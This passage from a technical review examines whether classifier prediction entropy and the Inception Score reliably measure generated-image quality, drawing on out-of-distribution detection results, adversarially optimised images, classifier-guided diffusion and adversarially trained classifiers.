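They then changed the guidance so that it also steered away from examples of bad images. SiT-XL/2's Q-Align quality rating rose from 2.32 to 2.53, but its Inception Score fell slightly, from 258.09 to 254.92, which raises the upper limit on its prediction entropy from 1.95 to 1.97 bits. Q-Align had also selected the bad examples, so some of the rise in its rating was expected. But HyperIQA's rating rose too, and the researchers found the images visibly better, an improvement that prediction entropy would not have shown.

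Q-Align and HyperIQA are automated measures rather than human judges, and five models are too few to estimate a correlation. But together with the human study by Stein and colleagues, these results are good evidence against ranking modern models by mean prediction entropy. The main evidence in favour is the informal comparison from 2016, in which some models had collapsed or produced hardly any recognisable objects. Failures this large probably still show up in the scores. Among models that all produce recognisable objects, a difference in entropy may come from stronger guidance, less variety or more neatly centred subjects. These factors vary less among samples from a single model with fixed settings, so entropy is more reasonable for sorting those samples than for choosing between models.

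## Evidence from out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to identify inputs that differ from a classifier's training data, for example so that a diagnostic system can refer an unfamiliar scan to a doctor. Many rely on the assumption that the classifier will be uncertain about such inputs. Grading generated images by prediction entropy relies on the same assumption, and also on the assumption that bad images differ from the classifier's training data.

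Detection experiments test the shared assumption without anyone judging image quality. Researchers know which images come from the classifier's own test set and which come from elsewhere, so they can count how often the classifier's uncertainty distinguishes the two.

### Confidence as a detector

The standard baseline comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their detector accepts an input as normal if the maximum softmax probability reaches a threshold. A detector based on entropy accepts it if the prediction entropy stays below one:

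$$\max_j p(y=j\mid x)\ge\tau\qquad\text{or}\qquad H(p(y\mid x))\le\tau'$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution. As in the Inception Score with a uniform marginal, this divergence equals $\log_2 K-H(p(y\mid x))$, so it ranks images in exactly the reverse order of entropy. The divergence's results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability, so findings about either score probably apply broadly to the other.

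Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with two numbers, the AUROC and the FPR@95. The AUROC is the chance that a random normal input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

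| Classifier's training data | OOD images | Mean top probability on OOD images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.88 |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters that are not digits | 86% | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Characters in printed typefaces | 92% | 0.85 |
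| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a digit classifier gave Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%, although the noise contained no digits. The top probability still distinguished noise from real digits fairly well, because most real digits got an even higher value. They conclude that the probability is misleading on its own but useful for ranking. This is another reason to compare the entropy of generated images with that of real data.

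### Judging one image and averaging over many

A detector has to decide about each input separately, whereas mean prediction entropy describes a whole set. The second task is statistically much easier. Suppose that the entropies of real and of bad images both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the means differ by $\Delta$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

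where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of only 0.36 standard deviations. A threshold that accepts 95% of the real images would also accept 90% of the bad ones, so the detector would be almost useless for sorting. But with 1,000 images in each set, the difference between the two means would be eight times its standard error. Real entropies are skewed, so these figures are only illustrative.

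Poor results on single images therefore don't prove that mean entropy is uninformative. But with enough samples, any systematic difference becomes statistically clear, even one unrelated to quality, such as how neatly a generator centres its objects. Averaging reduces random error, but not the error from treating uncertainty about the label as a sign of a bad image.

### Confident predictions on noise

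Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become extremely confident far from their training data, and also measured confidence on images with pixel values in the normal range. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurred them and stretched the contrast back to the full range. They also adjusted some noise images to make the classifier as confident as possible, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The following table gives the mean top probability of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, before and after a special form of retraining.

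| Images | Normal training | AUROC | Retrained on noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | – | 0.948 | – |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.263 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.764 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 0.757 | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.859 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.858 |
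| Adjusted noise | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.999 |

With normal training, the classifier was most confident about its own test images, as the usual reading predicts, unless someone had adjusted the images. The order of the other image sets is harder to reconcile with a measure of quality, because smoothed noise got a higher average probability than photographs of unfamiliar objects. A generator that produced this noise would have scored better than one that produced images of real classrooms.

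The adjusted noise looked nothing like a CIFAR-10 image, yet the classifier was almost always more confident about it than about real test images. Unadjusted samples from a generator are unlikely to be this extreme, but the result shows that noise close to ordinary noise can get a nearly perfect score.

For the retraining, Hein and colleagues added a penalty for confidence on noise to the usual loss. Let $Z$ be a noise image and $u$ any image within a distance of $\epsilon=0.3$ per pixel. Training minimises

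$$-\frac1N\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_j\,\log p(y=j\mid u)\Big]$$

with $\lambda=1$. The penalty is smallest when all classes have equal probability. The maximum over $u$ makes the training search for the worst case near each noise image, and this step proved necessary. A simpler version without it also reduced the average probability on ordinary noise to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, but left it at 0.985 on adjusted noise.

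Retraining changed the test error only slightly, from 8.87% to 8.44%, and made house numbers much easier to detect. But it barely changed confidence on the photographs from CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the classroom set. Good generators produce images whose structure resembles the training data, and Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on such images.

A retrained classifier would easily pass the basic check of giving noise a higher entropy than real images, but it would be no better at detecting realistic images from the wrong distribution. It would also widen the entropy gap between real images and noise, so the same generator could appear much closer to real data only because the entropy of noise had risen.

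### Uncertainty about the label and about the input

Li and colleagues object that a classifier's uncertainty is about the input's label, not about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. They call these label uncertainty and out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, and they tested where detectors fail because they use the first in place of the second.

Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that have several valid labels, usually because they show several objects, with ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes that the classifier did not train on. The AUROC was only about 0.6, so high entropy could hardly distinguish a normal photograph of several objects from an image of an unknown class.

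The opposite error, low entropy on an out-of-distribution image, is more dangerous for someone who uses low entropy to certify quality. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. The network confidently classified many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped completely with its confidence on real trucks. Larger networks made similar mistakes. ImageNet classifiers were about as confident on pictures of striped surfaces from a texture collection as on ImageNet photographs, and detecting the striped pictures was close to guessing. Li and colleagues don't identify the cause, but stripes are strong evidence for some ImageNet classes, such as zebra, and a classifier that relies on local patterns could be confident even when the picture contains no animal.

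These are selected examples, but the average error rates were also high. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD collections, the average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for entropy and two other scores computed from the logits. At the usual threshold, all four scores misclassified most OOD images as normal on average.

Suppose 500 of a generator's 10,000 samples are bad and are as easy to detect as the images in this test. A filter that keeps 95% of the good samples would discard 475 good samples and about 168 bad ones, so nearly three quarters of the discarded images would be good. About 332 bad samples would remain.

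### Ensembles, exposure to outliers and larger models

If one classifier is wrongly confident, several might disagree. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, and one averages their predictions. For a network with weights $\theta$, the entropy of the average prediction has two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta\mid x)$$

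The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the second measures their disagreement. If half of the networks assign probability 1 to a garbled digit being a 3 and the other half assign probability 1 to it being an 8, each network's entropy is zero, but the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. An ensemble can therefore flag an image that each of its members classifies with full confidence.

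Li and colleagues object to ensembles for the same reason they object to Bayesian methods. With unlimited normal data, the disagreement term would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They did not train an ensemble to test this, and the Bayesian experiment mentioned earlier varied only the weights of one linear layer.

The argument seems weaker for complete networks, because many settings of the weights could give the same predictions on every normal image but different predictions elsewhere, much as Mukhoti and colleagues' networks differed on OOD inputs. It may therefore be worth scoring samples with an ensemble, though this won't help with faults that don't affect any member's predictions.

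Another approach, outlier exposure, resembles the retraining by Hein and colleagues but uses real images instead of noise. The classifier learns its usual task and to give uniform predictions on a collection of outliers. Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier and found better detection on most of six OOD datasets, although MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers, did not become easier to detect. The retrained network was also less accurate on normal images. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of the known classes that came from other collections or had damage such as blur, fog or compression.

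Li and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy a serious drawback, since most users want a classifier to recognise a cat in fog. It may matter less to an evaluator of generated images, who doesn't need the correct label and could even find more uncertainty about a blurred cat useful. But the classifier might also become less sure about good images in an unusual style, so the evaluator would need to measure the entropy of varied real images again.

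Detection also depends on which outliers the classifier is trained on. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for unfamiliar objects whose training examples were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. By analogy, a classifier trained to make uncertain predictions on one generator's failures would probably detect similar failures best and might miss those of a different type of generator.

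Larger models detect out-of-distribution images better, but performance improves slowly with size. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of ImageNet-OOD. Unlike an ordinary detector, it was trained on examples of both. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC stayed below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the images that a linear one can't. However, every existing method they tried did worse than the linear classifier.

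A comparison of 54 models from nine architectures found that higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better detection, though results varied more among the most accurate models. Some of the best results came from models already trained on the broader ImageNet collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so its images were less new to them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) removes such differences by comparing 56 networks with the same architecture and training data but different training strategies. It finds that accuracy is an unreliable guide to detection, and that many of the 21 detectors it examines got worse when the training strategy changed.

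### How defenders of the detectors reply

Part of the defence of simple confidence scores is that they have been hard to beat. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the maximum softmax probability as a general-purpose baseline that is still difficult to surpass, and takes its success as evidence that one can detect OOD inputs without modelling $p(x)$. Li and colleagues agree that it remains competitive, but object that being competitive with other scores of the same kind doesn't make it reliable.

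They also argue that modelling $p(x)$ is not a simple solution. Suppose that normal data follow $N(0,1)$ and OOD data follow $N(2,1)$. The best density model of the normal data is centred on 0, but a model centred far to the left separates the two groups better because its density falls steadily from left to right across the data. A good density model is therefore not necessarily a good detector, so the failure of entropy does not justify replacing it with density.

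A more direct response is that the benchmarks can be flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines one on which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The supposedly OOD images included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised the AUROC to 0.911. It is therefore worth checking for such overlap before blaming the classifier for a low score. But the paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, whose argument also applies to benchmarks without this error, and the finding does not account for the dogs that were classified as trucks.

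*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by how well it discards incorrect predictions, rather than by how well it detects OOD inputs. Label uncertainty suits this task better than it suits OOD detection. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum probability to separate correct from incorrect predictions, the AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) found higher entropy among misclassified galaxy images and recommend it as a sign of unreliable predictions.

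This is a good defence of entropy as a warning that a label may be wrong. It helps less with unconditional samples, which have no correct label. A classifier is likely to misclassify a realistic image on the border between two classes, but the image is still a good sample. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) report that existing detectors have difficulty separating misclassified normal images from OOD images, and that this limitation has been overlooked. Someone who discards high-entropy samples faces the same difficulty.

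Changing the training can also make the classifier's outputs more informative. Prakash and colleagues replaced the usual logits with negative distances from an image's features to a learned centre for each class. They multiplied the distances by a constant during training and removed it for testing, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal galaxies, their classifier rejected nearly 90% more OOD images than the ordinary one. Their method also provides the distance to the nearest class centre. This distance can be large even when entropy is low, because an image could be far from every centre but still much closer to one than to the others.

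Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *EOOD* that out-of-distribution detectors often struggle because they use outputs designed for classification. Their method instead measures how information changes as an image passes through one block of the network. Its entropy is that of the network's internal features, not of the class probabilities.

| Training data and network | FPR@95, maximum probability | FPR@95, internal entropy |
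|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 78.1% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 79.7% | 59.8% |

To choose the block, Yang and colleagues compared training photographs with versions cut into nine pieces and shuffled. The shuffled versions resemble the misarranged images that concern people who evaluate generators. The results suggest that a network can retain evidence that an image is unfamiliar even when its class probabilities don't show it. They do not show that the internal score would track human ratings of generated images.

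### Regenerating unfamiliar images

An experiment with a diffusion model connects detection to generation more directly. In *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) add noise to a photograph, then remove it with a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet photographs. The regenerated image should have similar content if the input also comes from ImageNet, but should shift towards the kinds of image in the training data if the input comes from elsewhere.

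Fang and colleagues passed the original and regenerated versions of each photograph through a classifier trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet photographs, both versions had low entropy, with similar distributions. For photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, the originals had markedly higher entropy, and regeneration lowered it towards the ImageNet range. The results are shown in histograms without average values, so readers can see the direction of the change but not its size in bits.

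This result supports part of the usual reading. Moving an image towards the classifier's training distribution lowered its entropy, so low entropy carries some information about resemblance to that distribution. But the high-entropy originals were real photographs and the low-entropy versions were synthetic, so treating entropy as a general measure of realism would imply that the diffusion model had made real photographs more realistic. More plausibly, entropy fell because the regenerated images contained more of what the classifier associates with its classes.

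Fang and colleagues did not ask people to rate the regenerated images, so some images with low entropy may still have been poor. The diffusion model in their main experiments also received a class label, which could itself push images towards a recognisable class. If the histograms come from that model, entropy may have fallen more than it would with an unconditional model. Every regenerated image also began as a photograph, unlike ordinary samples, which are generated from noise.

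The effect may not extend to all unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues added noise to pictures of textures and found that another diffusion model trained on ImageNet often reconstructed them accurately, although it had not trained on textures. Such a model would barely change the image, so the entropy of the classifier's prediction would presumably barely change either. In the same study, the diffusion model's loss detected iNaturalist photographs as out-of-distribution fairly well but failed badly on textures, so iNaturalist may be a favourable case for regeneration.

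Fang and colleagues' detector compares the original image with a regenerated version in the classifier's features and logits, rather than using the regenerated image's entropy alone. With a ResNet-50 classifier, this gave an average AUROC of 0.847 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.693 for the maximum softmax probability. An older method that compares the two versions by their appearance got 0.493, about the same as guessing. Comparing the image with a reference evidently adds information that the classifier's confidence on the original image lacks. The comparison would be less useful for samples from the same diffusion model, which might reproduce its own faults when it regenerated them.

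### Which results carry over to generated samples

Individual failures are the evidence from out-of-distribution detection that applies most directly to generated images. If a classifier trained only on vehicles can confidently label a picture of a dog, then a confident prediction can't guarantee that a generated image belongs to the training distribution. An uncertain prediction doesn't necessarily mean a poor sample either, since crowded photographs can have several valid labels and a faithful generator should reproduce them. Both conclusions hold regardless of how often generators make a particular mistake.

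A generator trained on photographs rarely produces random pixels or a bare texture, so an AUROC for noise is a poor estimate of how well entropy would find its bad samples. Results for images close to the training data are more relevant and tend to be worse. Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary digit classifier and found a mean top probability of 0.463 on noise and 0.821 on handwritten letters. At the usual threshold, it accepted practically no noise but 37% of the letters. Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same pattern with text. For a network trained to identify parts of speech in newspaper articles, the AUROC was 0.80 for detecting words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

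*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on images from a single domain. A new training method improved detection of images from other domains and of unseen classes from the same domain, but the paper still describes detecting the unseen classes as largely unsolved. Like generated samples, these classes share the visual style of the training images.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because most detection benchmarks use objects from new classes. An unconditional generator trained on dogs is more likely to produce a malformed dog than a new kind of object. A change that preserves the class is called a covariate shift. Li and colleagues point out that the usual architectures and training methods are designed to keep predictions stable under such changes. A good classifier should still recognise a dog in poor light, and this stability can also keep its entropy low when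 the dog has an extra leg. Benchmarks with new classes may therefore overestimate how well entropy detects the faults of modern generators.

An evaluator can measure how well prediction entropy separates a generator's good images from its bad ones by having people label a sample and computing the AUROC. With 100 images in each group and an AUROC near 0.7, the standard error would be about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish a useful filter from guessing. The sample should be random. If the evaluator first selects the images with the lowest entropy, the bad images among them will be the ones the classifier fails to detect.

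ImageNet-O, one of the datasets used by Fang and colleagues, shows how much such selection can matter. It consists of images of unknown classes that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to known ones. On these images, the maximum softmax probability of a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.286, far worse than guessing. Switching to DenseNet-121 raised the AUROC to 0.473, which removed much of the reversal but still did not make confidence useful.

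## Experiments that optimise images for low entropy

In most of the research described so far, the generators produced their images without regard to the classifier that later scored them. A link between entropy and quality found in such images covers only the kinds of image those generators make. An optimiser that changes pixels to lower the entropy can produce images outside that range. It makes whatever change lowers the entropy fastest, even if nobody can see it.

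Salimans and colleagues anticipated this problem when they introduced the Inception Score. They advised using it only as a rough guide to models trained by an independent criterion. They warned that optimising it directly would lead to adversarial examples, which are images with small, often imperceptible alterations that change a classifier's output.

### Raising one class probability at a time

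Barratt and Sharma showed how easily this happens. A perfect score requires zero entropy for every image and equal use of all 1,000 classes, and their procedure pursues both:

1. Start from an image $x$ and pick a class $j$.
2. Compute the gradient of $p(y=j\mid x)$, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make the class more probable.
3. Move every pixel value by $\epsilon=0.001$ in the favourable direction: $x\leftarrow x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\,p(y=j\mid x)\big)$.
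4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times and output the result.
5. Go on to the next class for the next image, and return to the first class after the thousandth.

Starting from random pixels, the procedure reached an Inception Score of 986 out of 1,000. That implies a mean prediction entropy of at most 0.02 bits, compared with 1.97 bits for real ImageNet photographs. Starting from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, it reached a score of about 900, which implies an entropy of at most 0.15 bits. The best published scores at the time were around 10. Barratt and Sharma found that the altered GAN images looked no more natural than the originals.

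A hundred steps of 0.001 move each pixel value by at most 0.1. Such a small change is enough because there are so many pixels. As long as the gradient stays roughly constant, one step raises the logit of class $j$ by about

$$\epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial l_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

An input to the Inception network has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. If the average slope in this sum were 0.001, moving every value by 0.1 would raise the logit by about 27, which is more than enough to make one class almost certain.

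The score for altered noise is not very surprising, since Hein and colleagues also made a classifier almost fully confident about adjusted noise. The GAN result matters more to an evaluator, because anyone could add the same alteration as the last step of a real generator and greatly raise its score without improving its images.

Small changes can also make good images score badly. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, raised the prediction entropy of real ImageNet photographs by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01. The Inception Score fell from 250.74 to 2.88, although people could hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals. If the classes stayed balanced overall, the mean prediction entropy rose from about 2.0 to 8.4 bits, above the 6.5 bits that Barratt and Sharma measured for random pixels.

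### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the classifier's output, not its gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class, randomly changes one of them, and uses the new image to replace the current best for any class where the classifier gives the new image a higher probability.

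The experiments represented images in two ways. In one, the algorithm changed pixels individually, which produced something like television static. In the other, it evolved a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical, repeating patterns.

| Images | Generations | Median top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Static, digit classifier | 200 | 99.99% |
| Patterns, digit classifier | 200 | 99.99% |
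| Static, ImageNet classifier | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Patterns, ImageNet classifier | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| Real ImageNet validation photographs | – | 60.3% |

The evolved digits were unrecognisable. Their top probability of 99.99% implies a prediction entropy below 0.002 bits, which is lower than the average Karuvally measured for real digits with another classifier. On ImageNet, the typical pattern got a higher top probability than the typical photograph, and about the same as a correctly classified photograph (86.7%). Starting from static was much harder on ImageNet, but the algorithm still found images for 45 classes that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence.

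The patterns contained recognisable features of their target classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. Many patterns repeated a feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly, which is consistent with a classifier that treats each extra copy as extra evidence for the class. The evolved images had the features that distinguish a class but lacked everything else that makes a picture of it.

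Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which similarly produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence. Adding penalties that kept pixel values small or blurred the image a little at each step made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the confidence, to an average of 98.6% in one version.

A second classifier can detect many of these images. A network with the same architecture but different random starting weights gave the same label as the first network to 64% of the ImageNet patterns, but both networks were at least 99% confident for only 6%. Two networks with different architectures gave the same label to about a fifth. However, this check requires a second network that was not used in the optimisation. Evolving images against the average prediction of three networks still produced patterns with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

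Retraining the classifier with an extra class for fooling images had mixed results. On ImageNet, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On digits, the researchers repeated the cycle to produce a series of fifteen networks, but evolved images still fooled the last one with a median confidence of 99.15%.

### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

A penalty on pixel values is a crude way to keep images natural. A diffusion model trained on real images provides a much stronger constraint. Classifier guidance combines such a model with a classifier's gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs with various amounts of added noise, so that it could label half-finished images. At each step, the diffusion model proposes a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance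 $\Sigma$ for the next, slightly less noisy image. Guidance towards a class $y$ shifts the mean:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),\;\Sigma\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current noisy image and $s$ is the guidance scale. A larger $s$ in effect replaces $p(y\mid x)$ with $p(y\mid x)^s$, which favours images that the classifier labels with high confidence. The user chooses the class, so the results are no longer unconditional samples, even if the diffusion model was trained without labels.

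The table gives their results for 256 × 256 ImageNet images. The entropy column is the upper limit that follows from the Inception Score.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Mean prediction entropy, at most | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | None | 26.21 | 39.70 | 4.65 bits | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 4.92 bits | 0.56 | 0.65 |
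| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 3.39 bits | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | None | 10.94 | 100.98 | 3.31 bits | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 2.42 bits | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 1.82 bits | 0.88 | 0.32 |

More optimisation helped the model trained without labels. At a scale of 1, the guiding classifier gave the requested classes a probability of around 50%, but Dhariwal and Nichol looked at the pictures and found that they did not show those classes. At a scale of 10, the probability was nearly 100% and the pictures matched those classes much better.

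The model trained with labels had less to gain. Raising the scale from 1 to 10 increased its Inception Score by half, but doubled the FID and reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.32. Its entropy also fell below the roughly 2 bits of real photographs, so comparing it with real data would have revealed a warning sign that the Inception Score alone does not show.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, asked whether classifier guidance improves FID and the Inception Score simply because it is adversarial against classifiers like the Inception network, which both scores use. The guiding classifier was a different network, but adversarial examples often transfer between networks. They therefore developed classifier-free guidance, which also produced images of very high fidelity. So a diffusion model can get good scores without following a classifier's gradient, though adversarial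 effects may still contribute to the scores of models that do follow one.

### Why the guidance fades

Classifier guidance has a further problem, which bears directly on how to read low entropy. The gradient that steers the image is

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)=\sum_{i\neq y}p(i\mid x_t)\,\big(\nabla l_y-\nabla l_i\big)$$

The weights in this sum add up to $1-p(y\mid x_t)$. Once the classifier is almost certain of the requested class, they are close to zero and the guidance nearly stops.

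Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation*, found that the classifier's guidance usually vanishes too early. They tracked 5,000 images and counted the guidance as gone when the gradient's length fell below 0.15. In almost every case, this happened while the image was still noisy. They argue that an object's outline and colours are enough to identify it, so the entropy collapses before the fine features exist. From then on, the diffusion model fills in details such as a bird's beak or a petal's texture without the classifier's help.

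They used the entropy to detect this and strengthen the guidance. In place of a constant scale, they set

$$s=\gamma\,\frac{\log_2 K}{H(p(y\mid x_t))}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $\log_2 K$ is the highest possible entropy. On pure noise the fraction is about 1, and it grows as the prediction sharpens. Take 1,000 classes, with whatever the requested class does not get spread evenly over the others. As the requested class goes from a probability of 0.5 to 0.999, the total weight in the gradient shrinks by a factor of 500, from 0.5 to 0.001. Multiplied by the new scale, it only goes from $0.83\gamma$ to $0.47\gamma$.

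For the diffusion model trained without labels, rescaling alone improved the FID from 12.0 to 7.98, but recall fell from 0.44 to 0.40. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the guiding classifier with a penalty on low entropy, and the two changes together gave an FID of 6.78 and a recall of 0.45. For the model trained with labels, rescaling improved the FID from 4.59 to 4.01, and adding the retrained classifier worsened it slightly to 4.09.

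Part of the improvement might come simply from stronger guidance late in the process, so they compared several ways of providing it, using 5,000 images each. The FID was 20.17 with a constant scale, 19.84 with a fixed boost after a chosen step, 19.08 with a boost triggered by a weak gradient, and 16.56 with the entropy rule. Entropy seems to be a useful signal here, but in the opposite sense to the usual one, since low entropy on an unfinished image is a reason to keep working on it. (The guiding classifier trained on noisy images with their correct labels, so it had learned to be confident about them. An ordinary fixed classifier might be less certain at the same stage.)

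Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, put the entropy into the objective itself. Their method works with an ordinary classifier, which sees the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy one. Leaving aside two temperature settings, guidance follows the gradient of

$$\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda_t\,H(p(\cdot\mid x))$$

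so the optimiser gets credit for the requested class and also for remaining uncertain. The case of two classes shows what this does. With $p$ for the probability of the requested class and $H$ in nats, the slope of the objective with respect to the gap between the two logits is

$$(1-p)\left[1-\lambda_t\,p\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

Without the entropy term, the slope is positive however large $p$ becomes. With $\lambda_t=0.2$, the slope reaches zero at $p\approx0.994$ and is negative above that, so the guidance pushes $p$ down.

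The measured effect was small. On 10,000 ImageNet images at 128 × 128 pixels, the FID went from 5.34 to 5.30, precision from 0.78 to 0.77 and recall from 0.67 to 0.69. Javid and colleagues point out that the entropy term doesn't depend on which class the user requested, so it can push the image away from that class as well as away from overconfidence. They got an FID of 5.12 by replacing the entropy term with one that keeps the prediction close to a target distribution favouring the requested class. Their best result, 2.13 against a baseline of 2.19, comes from another variant of this kind, with a larger classifier and 50,000 images. FID depends on the number of images, so the 2.13 isn't comparable with the 5.30.

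### Adversarially trained classifiers

If tiny alterations can fool a classifier, an obvious remedy is to train it to resist them. Adversarial training replaces the usual loss $\mathcal L$ with its worst value near each training image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\kappa}\mathcal L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation finds the alteration $\delta$, no larger than $\kappa$, that increases the loss the most, and training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. An optimiser has to make larger changes to an image to raise a class probability under a classifier trained this way, and people are more likely to see those changes.

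Alfarra and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes the Inception network's score a better measure of image quality. They optimised noise images for confident predictions spread over all classes, much as Barratt and Sharma had done. Under the ordinary Inception network, optimised noise at CIFAR-10 size scored 94.87, eight times the score of real CIFAR-10 images. Under an adversarially trained Inception network, noise optimised the same way scored 1.01, compared with 9.94 for real images.

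| Images at CIFAR-10 size | Ordinary Inception | Adversarially trained Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 11.54 | 9.94 |
| Real, each pixel value altered by at most 0.005 | 2.62 | 5.49 |
| Real, each pixel value altered by at most 0.01 | 2.50 | 3.91 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 1.01 |

The trained network correctly scored the noise at the bottom of the scale. It was only partly successful with the real images, which still lost more than half of their score to alterations of 0.01. A score near 1 means that all the images got almost the same prediction, whether confident or uncertain, so the result for noise doesn't show that prediction entropy was high. Alfarra and colleagues don't report the entropies, and mean prediction entropy alone might not have identified the noise.

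FID had the same weakness, and the same remedy helped. Noise optimised to match the features of ImageNet photographs had an FID of 1.05 when computed with the ordinary network and 340 with the adversarially trained one.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust classifier to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the real images, drew a blurry starting image from it, and followed the gradient that raised the probability of the class. The results were recognisable pictures of the right objects rather than static.

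Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet samples had an Inception Score of 259.0, measured with a separate network, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN at a slightly different image size. But their FID was much worse, at 36.0 compared with 7.4. They attribute the contrast to their samples being essentially adversarial examples, which produce the confident predictions that the Inception Score rewards. Adversarial training therefore makes low entropy a safer target, because the optimiser has to produce something recognisable, but low entropy still doesn't guarantee that the samples resemble real photographs.

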